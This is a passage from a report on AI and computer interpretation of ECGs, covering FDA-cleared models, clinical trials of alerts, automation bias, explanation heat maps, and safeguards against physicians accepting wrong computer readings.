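| Low ejection fraction | Nothing reliable | Echocardiogram |
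| Pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) | Nothing reliable | Catheterization of the right side of the heart |

According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, human readers are generally ill-equipped to recognize the subtle patterns of early heart muscle disease. An overreader who sees "low ejection fraction" on an ECG can confirm that the recording is clean and belongs to the right patient, but cannot confirm the prediction.

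Such models are already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Tempus ECG-Low EF on July 15, 2025, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) database. It cleared a similar model from Anumana 13 days later and Tempus ECG-PH, a model for detecting signs of pulmonary hypertension, on August 21, 2026. This kind of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency classifies all three as "notification software".

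According to Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, the FDA cleared the third model for patients aged 40 or older who have symptoms such as shortness of breath and no known pulmonary hypertension. The model gives a yes-or-no answer, which physicians should interpret together with the original ECG, the symptoms and other tests. The original ECG could show physicians a pacemaker, which rules out using the model, but not whether the pressure in the lungs is high.

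Many positive results from such models will be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital patients have a low ejection fraction. With the sensitivity and specificity that Tsai, Lin and colleagues report, the model would flag 36 of the 50. It would also flag about 104 of the other 950, so about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

Bittencourt worries that clinicians will report conclusions they can't see on the tracing because they assume the software reads it better than they do. That would be a lapse for a conventional diagnosis, but physicians can't see a low ejection fraction on the tracing. They can only decide whether the alert, together with what else they know about the patient, justifies an echocardiogram. Reliance on these models therefore has to be measured by what physicians do after an alert.

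### What clinicians did after an alert

The largest trial of such alerts, EAGLE, involved 120 American primary care teams and 22,641 patients, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. In half of the trial, patients received usual care. In the other half, the model checked every ECG for a low ejection fraction, and clinicians received an email about each positive result suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received reminders if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so. The reminders came weekly, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*. Any response rate from EAGLE therefore partly reflects repeated reminders.

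Physicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the alerts and 1.6% without. Among patients the model flagged, the rates were 19.5% and 14.5%, so the alerts led to about one extra diagnosis for every 20 patients. The total number of echocardiograms hardly changed, but according to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, clinicians directed more of them to patients with positive results.

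Tsai, Lin and colleagues tested alerts on 13,631 patients treated by non-cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. They assigned patients to two groups by medical record number. The model analyzed everyone's ECG, but physicians saw alerts only for patients in one group.

| Patients the model flagged | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
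| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 79 | 50 |
| Share of echocardiograms that found it | 34% | 20% |
| Saw a cardiologist | 29.3% | 23.5% |

Physicians did not order an echocardiogram for 63% of the patients with an alert. Some of these patients may have had a normal echocardiogram shortly before or been too ill for the result to matter, so physicians didn't necessarily ignore all of those alerts. The alerts also didn't cause all 231 echocardiograms, because physicians ordered slightly more of them for flagged patients when they saw no alert, though the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis. The 37% therefore doesn't measure how often physicians followed the model.

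The alerts did help physicians find more cases, though it isn't obvious how. The model had flagged every patient in the table, so physicians couldn't use the alert to choose which of them to scan. The additional cardiology consultations may have helped them choose better, but the researchers decided to examine consultations only after seeing the data, so this explanation is tentative. The same physicians could also have patients in both groups. If they became used to receiving alerts, they may have taken the absence of one as reassurance about a patient in the other group, which would exaggerate the benefit.

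The trial provides limited evidence on whether low-risk ratings from the model falsely reassured physicians. If they had, physicians should have made fewer diagnoses among low-risk patients in the alert group than in the control group. They made slightly more (hazard ratio 1.21), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 2.16 is also consistent with a reduction of a third.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combines these two trials with a smaller one of pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Together, the three trials show a 36% increase in new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Neither of the two larger trials was designed to test whether patients live longer or stay out of the hospital, and 30-day mortality in Taiwan was almost the same in both groups.

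### Models that look for blocked arteries

Occlusion myocardial infarction is a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. A model's prediction of it is partly checkable, because an expert in the subtle signs can often find them on the tracing. An emergency physician who has never learned those signs can't check the prediction that way, much as with a prediction of low ejection fraction, but here the decision can't wait for a routine scan.

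According to Powerful Medical, Queen of Hearts sorts ECGs into three categories, including "STEMI / STEMI Equivalent", which indicates an active blockage. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) describes a test of the model on the first ECGs of 1,032 patients at three centers, for whom the hospital had started its emergency procedure for a suspected STEMI. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed this kind of heart attack in 601 patients. The model detected 553 of these (92%), compared with 427 (71%) for standard triage.

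The reported false positive rates are 7.9% for the model and 41.8% for standard triage. The 41.8% is the share of emergency activations that turned out to be false alarms (431 of 1,032), whereas a false positive rate normally means the share of patients without the disease whom a test flags. If the 7.9% is also a share of all 1,032 patients, the model flagged about 82 of the 431 patients without a STEMI, or 19%.

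The selection of patients also favors the model. The study included patients only if standard triage eventually led to an activation, so it counts all of standard triage's false alarms at those centers. It left out emergency patients for whom nobody called the team. The model might have raised false alarms for some of them, and it might also have found heart attacks that everyone missed. Only a study of all patients with chest pain could show how the model and standard triage compare.

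*AI powered ECG interpretation found better than standard ECG in acute MI*, in Medical Dialogues, reports that Powerful Medical supported the research. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli called for caution and for further tests on new patients. In *PMcardio reports positive RCT results and late breaking clinical science* (2025), the company claims that its platform has twice the sensitivity of current care, but the ratio was 1.3 in the study of 1,032 patients.

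The researchers ran the model on old ECGs, so no physician saw its answers while treating these patients. The results can't show whether physicians would have believed the 553 correct detections or sent home any of the 48 patients whose heart attack the model missed. Powerful Medical also reports improved detection and fewer false activations in studies that included DIFOCCULT-3, a randomized trial. A trial in which clinicians use the model could answer those questions if researchers recorded what the clinicians did when they disagreed with it.

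### What the US authorization allows

In September 2026, Yesil (2026) reported in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Queen of Hearts, an AI tool for heart attacks that are hard to detect. Powerful Medical (2026) calls this the first FDA authorization for an AI model that detects acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist. The FDA used its De Novo procedure, which is for new types of devices with no equivalent on the market.

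Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* limits the model to patients aged 22 or older who have symptoms of a possible acute coronary syndrome and whose first ECG seems to show a low or uncertain risk. It bars clinicians from changing standard care because of a negative result or basing treatment on the model's result alone, and it calls for a cardiology specialist to review the model's findings.

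Under these conditions, physicians can use a positive result from the model to suspect a heart attack, but they can't use a negative result to dismiss a suspicion. That should prevent the most dangerous kind of automation bias, in which a physician stops worrying because the computer found nothing. It also means American hospitals can't use the model to achieve the reduction in false alarms reported in the 1,032-patient study, because preventing a false alarm would require canceling the emergency procedure after a negative result.

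The more relevant patients in the study are the 174 whose heart attacks standard triage did not detect on the first ECG. Their ECGs presumably looked less alarming, like those for which the FDA has authorized the model. But standard triage later recognized all of these heart attacks, so these patients differ from those in whom nobody ever suspected one.

The European instructions are less specific. They describe the result as advice that a trained professional should interpret together with the patient's symptoms and history, and don't explicitly forbid changing care after a negative result. A busy physician on either continent could be reassured by a negative result, whatever the instructions say. No published study seems to have measured how often that happens.

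### Experiments with wrong AI advice

No published experiment appears to have given physicians wrong ECG readings from a working deep-learning model. The closest is the Siena experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, in which some of the supposed AI advice was deliberately wrong, but they did not report the results for right and wrong advice separately. The older experiments by Hillson, Tsai and Novotny measured how physicians respond to a wrong diagnosis, but the physicians had no reason to think the diagnosis came from anything more advanced than an ordinary ECG machine.

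Experiments in other fields show that physicians still accept wrong advice when it is labeled as AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which moderately experienced radiologists were right 81.3% of the time when a supposed AI product gave the right rating and 24.8% of the time when it gave a wrong one. The 24.8% figure is closer to the result for inexperienced radiologists than to the result for very experienced ones.

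Chatbots can explain a wrong diagnosis in fluent, confident language. *Augmentation or erosion* says this plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested it directly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group, the investigators had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

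The study compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so the difference it found combines the harm of the first with the benefit of the second, as do the drops of 43 and 59 points in Brno. About 30% of participants did not consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference. The cases were general medical ones, not ECGs.

General chatbots did poorly in early tests of reading ECGs. *Evaluation of AI-based ECG analysis accuracy using Chat GPT-4 and Gemini* (2025) compared the chatbots' readings of ECGs from 130 patients with the consensus of three heart rhythm specialists and found that both had low accuracy. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is a poor guide to what a physician would get by uploading an ECG today. It also doesn't show how many physicians would believe the answer.

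### Heat maps and other explanations

Developers often try to make a model's errors easier to catch by showing which parts of the tracing contributed most to its prediction, for example by coloring them in a heat map. If a model reports a heart attack and the map highlights an electrical artifact, a physician has good reason to doubt the reading. But the map shows only location. A red patch over the ST segment in lead V2 doesn't show whether the prediction was based on the segment being too high, too low or the wrong shape.

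Storås and colleagues showed heat maps from their sex-prediction model to two physicians with experience in general and internal medicine. Neither could find a feature of the ECG that the maps consistently highlighted. The physicians expected the maps to highlight the same part of each heartbeat, since the heartbeats on an ECG look much alike, but usually they did not. In 93.3% of the maps for women and 60% of those for men, almost everything was dark blue, meaning that the model had found nothing characteristic. The physicians guessed that the model had learned to recognize men and labeled everyone else female, and their confidence in it fell.

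This is weak evidence against heat maps, because it comes from two physicians, neither described as a cardiologist, doing a task that people can't do. Lower confidence may also have been appropriate, since the model was right only 74% of the time on its test set. A useful explanation would lower confidence more when the model is wrong than when it is right. The study couldn't test this, because it used heat maps only for ECGs that the model had classified correctly.

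Other methods have given more sensible results. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes maps for a model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. The maps mainly highlighted the ST segment and T wave, where a cardiologist might also look. This makes the model more believable in general, but it doesn't show that a physician could use a map to recognize an error in a particular patient's reading.

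Explanations can also make physicians accept wrong advice. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites an experiment in which explanations increased acceptance of the AI's advice whether or not it was right. The ECG evidence is compatible with this. In Würzburg, marking the relevant segments made physicians look at them more but didn't clearly improve their accuracy, and readers in Siena didn't rate correct explanations significantly higher than faulty ones.

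*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, based on interviews with 23 clinicians in the English health service, found that they valued explanations from an AI system but didn't consider them essential if the system was accurate. That view is reasonable for a model that predicts ejection fraction, because an echocardiogram is a much better check on the prediction than a heat map.

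### Whether a more accurate program misleads more physicians

Bittencourt argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias, because users come to see them as reliable. Each remaining error would then be more likely to get past the physician. The editorial offers no ECG data for this, but the argument is plausible, and its consequences are easy to calculate. If *e* is the share of readings that are wrong and *a* the acceptance rate, then

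misled readings per 100 ECGs = 100 × *e* × *a*.

Suppose an older program misreads 10% of ECGs and physicians accept 40% of its errors. A newer one misreads only 2%, but physicians trust it more and so accept 80% of its errors.

| Program | Wrong readings per 100 ECGs | Acceptance rate | Misled readings per 100 ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older program | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Much better program | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
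| Much better program, never questioned | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Slightly better program | 8 | 55% | 4.4 |
| Much better program in a new hospital where it does worse | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

The much better program misleads fewer physicians, even though they are twice as likely to accept each of its errors. A more accurate program misleads more physicians only if acceptance rises by a larger factor than errors fall. Starting from 40%, acceptance can rise at most two and a half times, so a program with one-fifth as many errors would mislead fewer physicians even if they never checked it. A small reduction in errors may not be enough to offset the rise in acceptance, as the fourth row shows.

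The last row shows the more serious problem for deep-learning models. Physicians' trust in a program depends on their experience with it and may change slowly. If the hospital buys new ECG machines or starts treating different kinds of patients, the program's error rate could triple before anyone notices.

The calculation also assumes that only one person checks the reading. Suppose an overreader later reviews each ECG, accepts errors at the same rate as the ordering physician, and makes mistakes unrelated to the physician's. Then 1.6 errors per 100 ECGs get past both readers with the older program (10 × 0.4 × 0.4) and 1.3 with the newer one (2 × 0.8 × 0.8). With a third such reader, fewer errors would get through with the older program (0.6) than with the newer one (1.0), because readers who trust the computer less catch a larger share of its errors.

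Counting errors treats them as equally harmful. The newer program's errors would have to do two and a half times as much harm on average as the older program's to cancel its advantage with a single reader. That could happen if the newer program eliminated mainly trivial mistakes but still missed the same blocked arteries. Physicians would also have made some of the accepted errors without the computer, so both programs cause fewer errors than the table suggests.

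Two of the chart reviews of atrial fibrillation resemble the example. Physicians left a false reading uncorrected in 24% of the patients who had one in the American hospital review by Bogun and colleagues, compared with 47% in Swedish primary care. But the Swedish program was wrong less often. Of all patients for whom the computer reported atrial fibrillation, 8.5% (92 of 1,085) had an uncorrected false reading in the American review, compared with 3.6% to 4.9% in Sweden. The physicians and patients also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that better software caused the higher acceptance rate.

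Physicians may trust deep-learning models more than the programs they have now. Several of the English clinicians had learned to "ignore the automated rule", according to *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024). One recalled a printout with "STEMI" at the top but no STEMI on the tracing. The same clinicians were positive about new AI systems, and most of their bad experiences presumably involved older programs. Novices' trust in AI also rose during the Siena experiment, though reported trust doesn't always match behavior.

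A direct test would randomly assign physicians to a program that is wrong on 10% of ECGs or one that is wrong on 2%, and include the same few wrong readings in both. If Bittencourt is right, physicians with the more accurate program would accept more of these shared errors. Nobody seems to have done this experiment with ECGs, perhaps because it would be laborious. At a 2% error rate, a physician has to read 500 ECGs to encounter ten errors, which is five times as many ECGs as the Brno fellows read in each phase.

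## Ways to keep a wrong computer reading from being accepted

Even a very accurate program misreads some ECGs, so hospitals need ways to keep physicians from accepting its errors. The most direct way to test a safeguard would be to give physicians the same wrong computer readings with and without it, and count how many they accept each way. Most researchers have instead measured physicians' average accuracy, which can improve even if physicians accept as many wrong readings as before.

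| Safeguard | Main evidence | What it says about wrong computer readings |
|---|---|---|
| Overreading | Hospital records | How many errors overreaders correct, without a randomized comparison |
| Own diagnosis before the computer's | Siena experiment | Little, because the accuracy figures combine right and wrong advice |
| Several diagnoses instead of one | Brno experiment | Little, because the right diagnosis was always on the list |
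| Guided step-by-step reading | Two experiments | Nothing direct |
| Checklist | Experiment with 16 residents | Nothing direct, because the residents checked their own readings |
| Cautious wording or fewer statements | Expert proposals and single cases | Nothing about acceptance rates |
| Second check before long-term treatment | Nine consultations in Sweden | The cardiologist caught all nine errors |

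### Overreading every ECG

Novotny and colleagues cite professional recommendations that a physician overread every computer reading. Schläpfer and Wellens add that the overreader should be experienced, and Katoh and colleagues call expert overreading essential. It is less clear who counts as an expert. According to *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, most proposed standards for ECG readers are based on consensus, not on trials that measured patient outcomes.

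American cardiologists have a more specific rule for atrial fibrillation. *2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar and Chung, 2024) recommends that a clinician make any first diagnosis by looking at the tracing, whatever device recorded it. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* lists this in the strongest class of recommendation, based on evidence from nonrandomized studies. But a physician who sees "atrial fibrillation" on the printout, looks at the tracing and wrongly agrees has followed the rule and still accepted a false reading.

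Overreading also often happens after treatment has begun, and the overreader may know little about the patient. In the study by Anh and colleagues, cardiologists who didn't know the patient corrected fewer false readings than those treating the patient. Sending the overreader the patient's symptoms and earlier ECGs might narrow that gap with little extra work.

The main drawback of overreading is the time it takes. Katoh and colleagues advise overreaders to begin by doubting the program's measurements and diagnosis, then to look for findings it left out, which they acknowledge can take a lot of time. In the 50,000 Japanese checkup ECGs, overreaders found one inappropriate reading for every 45 ECGs, and one that concerned atrial fibrillation for every 926. At a minute per ECG, that is about 15 hours of work for each error about atrial fibrillation. The yield would be much higher at a cardiology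 clinic, where more patients have abnormal rhythms.

### Reading the tracing before the computer's diagnosis

Software could hide the computer reading until the physician has entered a diagnosis. The physician then can't anchor on the computer's answer but may anchor on their own, as readers in the Siena experiment seem to have done. Those readers ended up less accurate than those who saw the advice from the start, though the result doesn't show which group accepted more wrong advice.

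Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest showing physicians the computer's diagnosis only if they ask for it, but did not test this. Of their 23 physicians, 14 preferred having a written diagnosis on the ECG, and some said they already interpreted the ECG themselves before considering it.

If the computer's diagnosis is shown only on request, a physician who is confidently wrong won't ask for it. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among the Brno fellows, so many of the physicians who most needed the diagnosis might never see it. A hospital would probably also want to show heart attack warnings automatically, since a physician who has overlooked a heart attack has no reason to ask.

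Both versions lose some of the time that computer readings save, which was about a quarter in the experiments by Hillson and by Brailer. For a cardiologist who reads 100 ECGs a day and needs a minute for each without help, losing that saving would add about 25 minutes a day, plus the time to compare the two diagnoses, but a resident who reads five ECGs on a shift would hardly notice the difference.

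### Several diagnoses instead of one

In the last phase of the Brno experiment, the fellows had to choose among four diagnoses for each ECG, one of which was right. Novotny and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.43 for a correct answer. Like the paper's other odds ratios, this one apparently uses a single wrong diagnosis as its baseline. The odds ratio for no diagnosis was 1.40, so the odds of a correct answer were about 3.2 times (4.43 / 1.40) as high with four diagnoses as with none. That would raise the cardiology fellows from about 50% correct to 76%, and the other fellows from about 35% to 63%.

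Novotny and colleagues recommend printing several diagnoses with every ECG. But ordinary test-taking could explain why fellows did better when shown four diagnoses just as well as not having a single diagnosis to anchor on. Fellows who could have read the ECG correctly without help would pick the right diagnosis, and the others could rule out some of the four and sometimes guess correctly among the rest.

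| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis shown (estimate) | 50% | 35% |
| Guess among all four | 63% | 51% |
| Rule out one, then guess | 67% | 57% |
| Rule out two, then guess | 75% | 68% |
| Four diagnoses shown (estimate) | 76% | 63% |

Ruling out two implausible diagnoses would produce nearly all of the cardiology fellows' gain, and the other fellows would need to rule out fewer than two on average. A real program can't guarantee that its list includes the right diagnosis.

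Practice may have helped too, because this phase always came last. Novotny and colleagues accept that some self-training is possible.

The comparison with a single diagnosis is also less favorable than it looks, because half of the single diagnoses in Brno were wrong. If *q* is the share of single diagnoses that are right, the cardiology fellows' scores on right and wrong diagnoses give

accuracy with a single diagnosis = *q* × 84.9% + (1 − *q*) × 41.7%.

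This exceeds 76% once *q* is above about 80%. For the other fellows, a single diagnosis does better than four once it is right about 60% of the time. If the program were right on 88% of ECGs, both groups would average about 80% with a single diagnosis. These rough estimates suggest that listing four diagnoses is better suited to statements that are often wrong, such as those about unusual rhythms, than to routine readings. Listing four could still prevent some dangerous mistakes even if it lowered the average score, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

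### Guided reading and checklists

Another approach is to make the physician examine the whole tracing before settling on a diagnosis. Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *A computer-human interaction model to improve the diagnostic accuracy*, built software that spreads the ECG over five screens. The reader interprets the rhythm, then the P waves, then the limb leads, then the QRS complexes and chest leads, and finally reviews all 12 leads together. The software requires the reader to complete each step before moving on.

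Readers using the software averaged 58.9% accuracy, compared with 45.5% in a separate group that read the same ECGs in the usual way. The confidence interval for the difference was 4.5 to 22.4 points, but in another test the probability that the software group was more accurate was only 92%, below the usual standard. The software group may simply have included better readers. Readers using the software also took six times as long.

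A second experiment dealt with that problem by having most participants use both methods, on five ECGs each. This version of the software also suggested diagnoses based on what the reader had entered. *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports accuracy of 51.4% with the software and 42.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The two experiments had 80 participants in total, according to *Interactive computing to augment the human interpretation of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Cairns, 2018).

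Reading an ECG with the software took 630 seconds, compared with 109 for the usual method. If the 8.7-point gain is real, each additional correct diagnosis took about 100 extra minutes of reading. People became about 130 seconds faster as they got used to the software, but that is still far too slow for a patient with chest pain.

The gain itself is doubtful. The paper breaks down 139 of the 160 readings made with the software by the number of suggestions. Readers were right on 58 of these, or 42%, no better than without the software. Even if they had been right on all 21 others, the total would be only 49%, so the 51.4% must come from a different set of readings or be wrong. The paper also highlights that readers were right 70% of the time when the software made seven suggestions, but there were only ten such readings. With eight suggestions, they were right on two out of eight.

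The suggestions included the right diagnosis in only 53 of the 139 readings (38%). They also weren't an independent check, because a reader who missed the P waves would get suggestions that fitted a rhythm without them. Cairns and colleagues don't report how often readers accepted a wrong suggestion in the other 86 readings.

A checklist is a quick way to review an ECG interpretation. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues asked 16 cardiology residents to interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then check each interpretation. For half of the ECGs, the researchers gave the residents a list of six things to examine: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischemia and intervals. For the other half, they only told the residents to check their interpretation.

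| | Checklist | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per ECG | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Time spent checking | 32 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Share of leads the resident looked at | 65% | 55% |

The residents had made 1.5 errors per ECG on average, so the checklist removed about 18% of them and the plain instruction about 3%. The checklist took about 48 more seconds than the plain instruction for each additional error corrected. These errors were often smaller than a wrong overall diagnosis, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 100 minutes for guided reading, but the difference is very large. The result also suggests that telling physicians to double-check achieves little on its own.

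Sibbald and colleagues note that the checklist's benefit could come entirely from the extra time. In an earlier experiment on heart examinations, a checklist helped only when physicians could examine the simulated patient again, so it probably has to be used with the tracing in view. None of the residents saw a computer reading. A checklist might make a resident who has accepted a false "atrial fibrillation" look again for P waves, or the resident might tick off "rhythm" because the printout has already named it.

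### Changing what the program prints

Manufacturers could word uncertain statements more tentatively. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Mason, Hancock and Gettes, 2007) lists 117 standard statements and modifiers such as "possible", "probable" and "borderline". It does not set diagnostic criteria for the statements, so "possible infarct" can mean a 30% chance on one machine and a 60% chance on another. A percentage would be clearer, but a program's positive predictive value depends on the patients being tested, so each clinic would need its own figures.

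Japan's task force on automated diagnosis recommends separating a program's findings from its diagnoses. Katoh and colleagues, for example, class "abnormal Q wave" as a finding and "suspected previous myocardial infarction" as a diagnosis. A physician who reads only the finding still has to decide what it means. Under this approach, a program should report a "Brugada type" abnormality instead of suspected Brugada syndrome, a condition associated with sudden death in young people, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's fainting spells and family history.

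The task force lists 24 terms for findings and 97 for diagnoses, and adds "possible" to many diagnoses for when the result isn't definitive. It also advises manufacturers to explain difficult terms to non-specialists and to drop nine terms with little clinical meaning, such as "clockwise rotation". The recommendations came from expert discussion and aren't binding, partly because sudden changes in familiar terms could confuse physicians. The task force did not test whether the new wording would make physicians accept fewer errors.

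The list does not include "possible atrial fibrillation", although false readings of this rhythm have led physicians to prescribe unnecessary anticoagulants. A program could instead print "irregular rhythm, no P waves found", so the physician would know what to check.

Another option is for the computer to leave out statements that are often wrong. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai deleted "anterior infarct" from nearly half of the reports that contained it, but suppressing the statement would also remove it from the reports where they kept it.

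Katoh and colleagues describe a 46-year-old man who had an ECG at a company checkup about a month after treatment for an acute coronary syndrome. The printout listed only suspected Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra pathway connects the atria and ventricles. That diagnosis was probably right, but the program reported none of the obvious signs of infarction or ischemia. In another of their cases, a 54-year-old man's printouts correctly reported right bundle branch block every year until one reported "pacemaker rhythm" instead, although the tracing had no pacing spikes.

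Katoh and colleagues suspect that some programs skip or hide further findings once they reach certain diagnoses. They can't confirm this because manufacturers don't publish the details, and they estimate from experience that it affects only 0.1% to 0.2% of checkup ECGs. In other cases, though, they want programs to hide more findings. One healthy 36-year-old man's printout correctly reported right bundle branch block, then listed acute infarctions in three parts of the heart. Hiding findings that the main diagnosis explains would have removed those false infarction readings. Doing so is dangerous, however, when the main diagnosis is wrong or the patient has a second problem that it doesn't explain.

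### A second check before long-term treatment

A hospital or clinic could concentrate on the errors that lead to years of treatment. Before a patient starts an anticoagulant for newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a second reader would examine the original tracing, preferably without seeing the computer's diagnosis. There is usually time for this, because a patient with a 5% yearly risk of stroke has a risk of about 0.03% over two days.

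The Swedish primary care centers, in a region of 200,000 people, had 988 patients with a computer reading of atrial fibrillation or flutter in six months, or about 38 a week. At two minutes each, one reader could check them all in a little over an hour a week, and many of the patients probably already had the diagnosis. If the reader caught 72% of the errors, as overreading cardiologists did in the study by Anh and colleagues, about nine of the 12 patients given an unnecessary anticoagulant would have avoided it. The number could be lower, since errors that have already misled one physician may be harder than average to catch.

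The check would also have to cover portable and wearable ECG devices. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society/Japanese Circulation Society* statement on these devices warns that some clinicians have been relying on inaccurate ones to treat abnormal rhythms.

A second reader won't always settle the question. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, two cardiologists agreed on 86.1% of 1,843 ECGs, but most of those showed no atrial fibrillation. Both diagnosed it on only 144 (53%) of the 270 ECGs where at least one of them did. They agreed less often when the recording was poor. A 12-lead ECG should be easier to read, but if the second reader is unsure, the patient needs another recording before the prescription.
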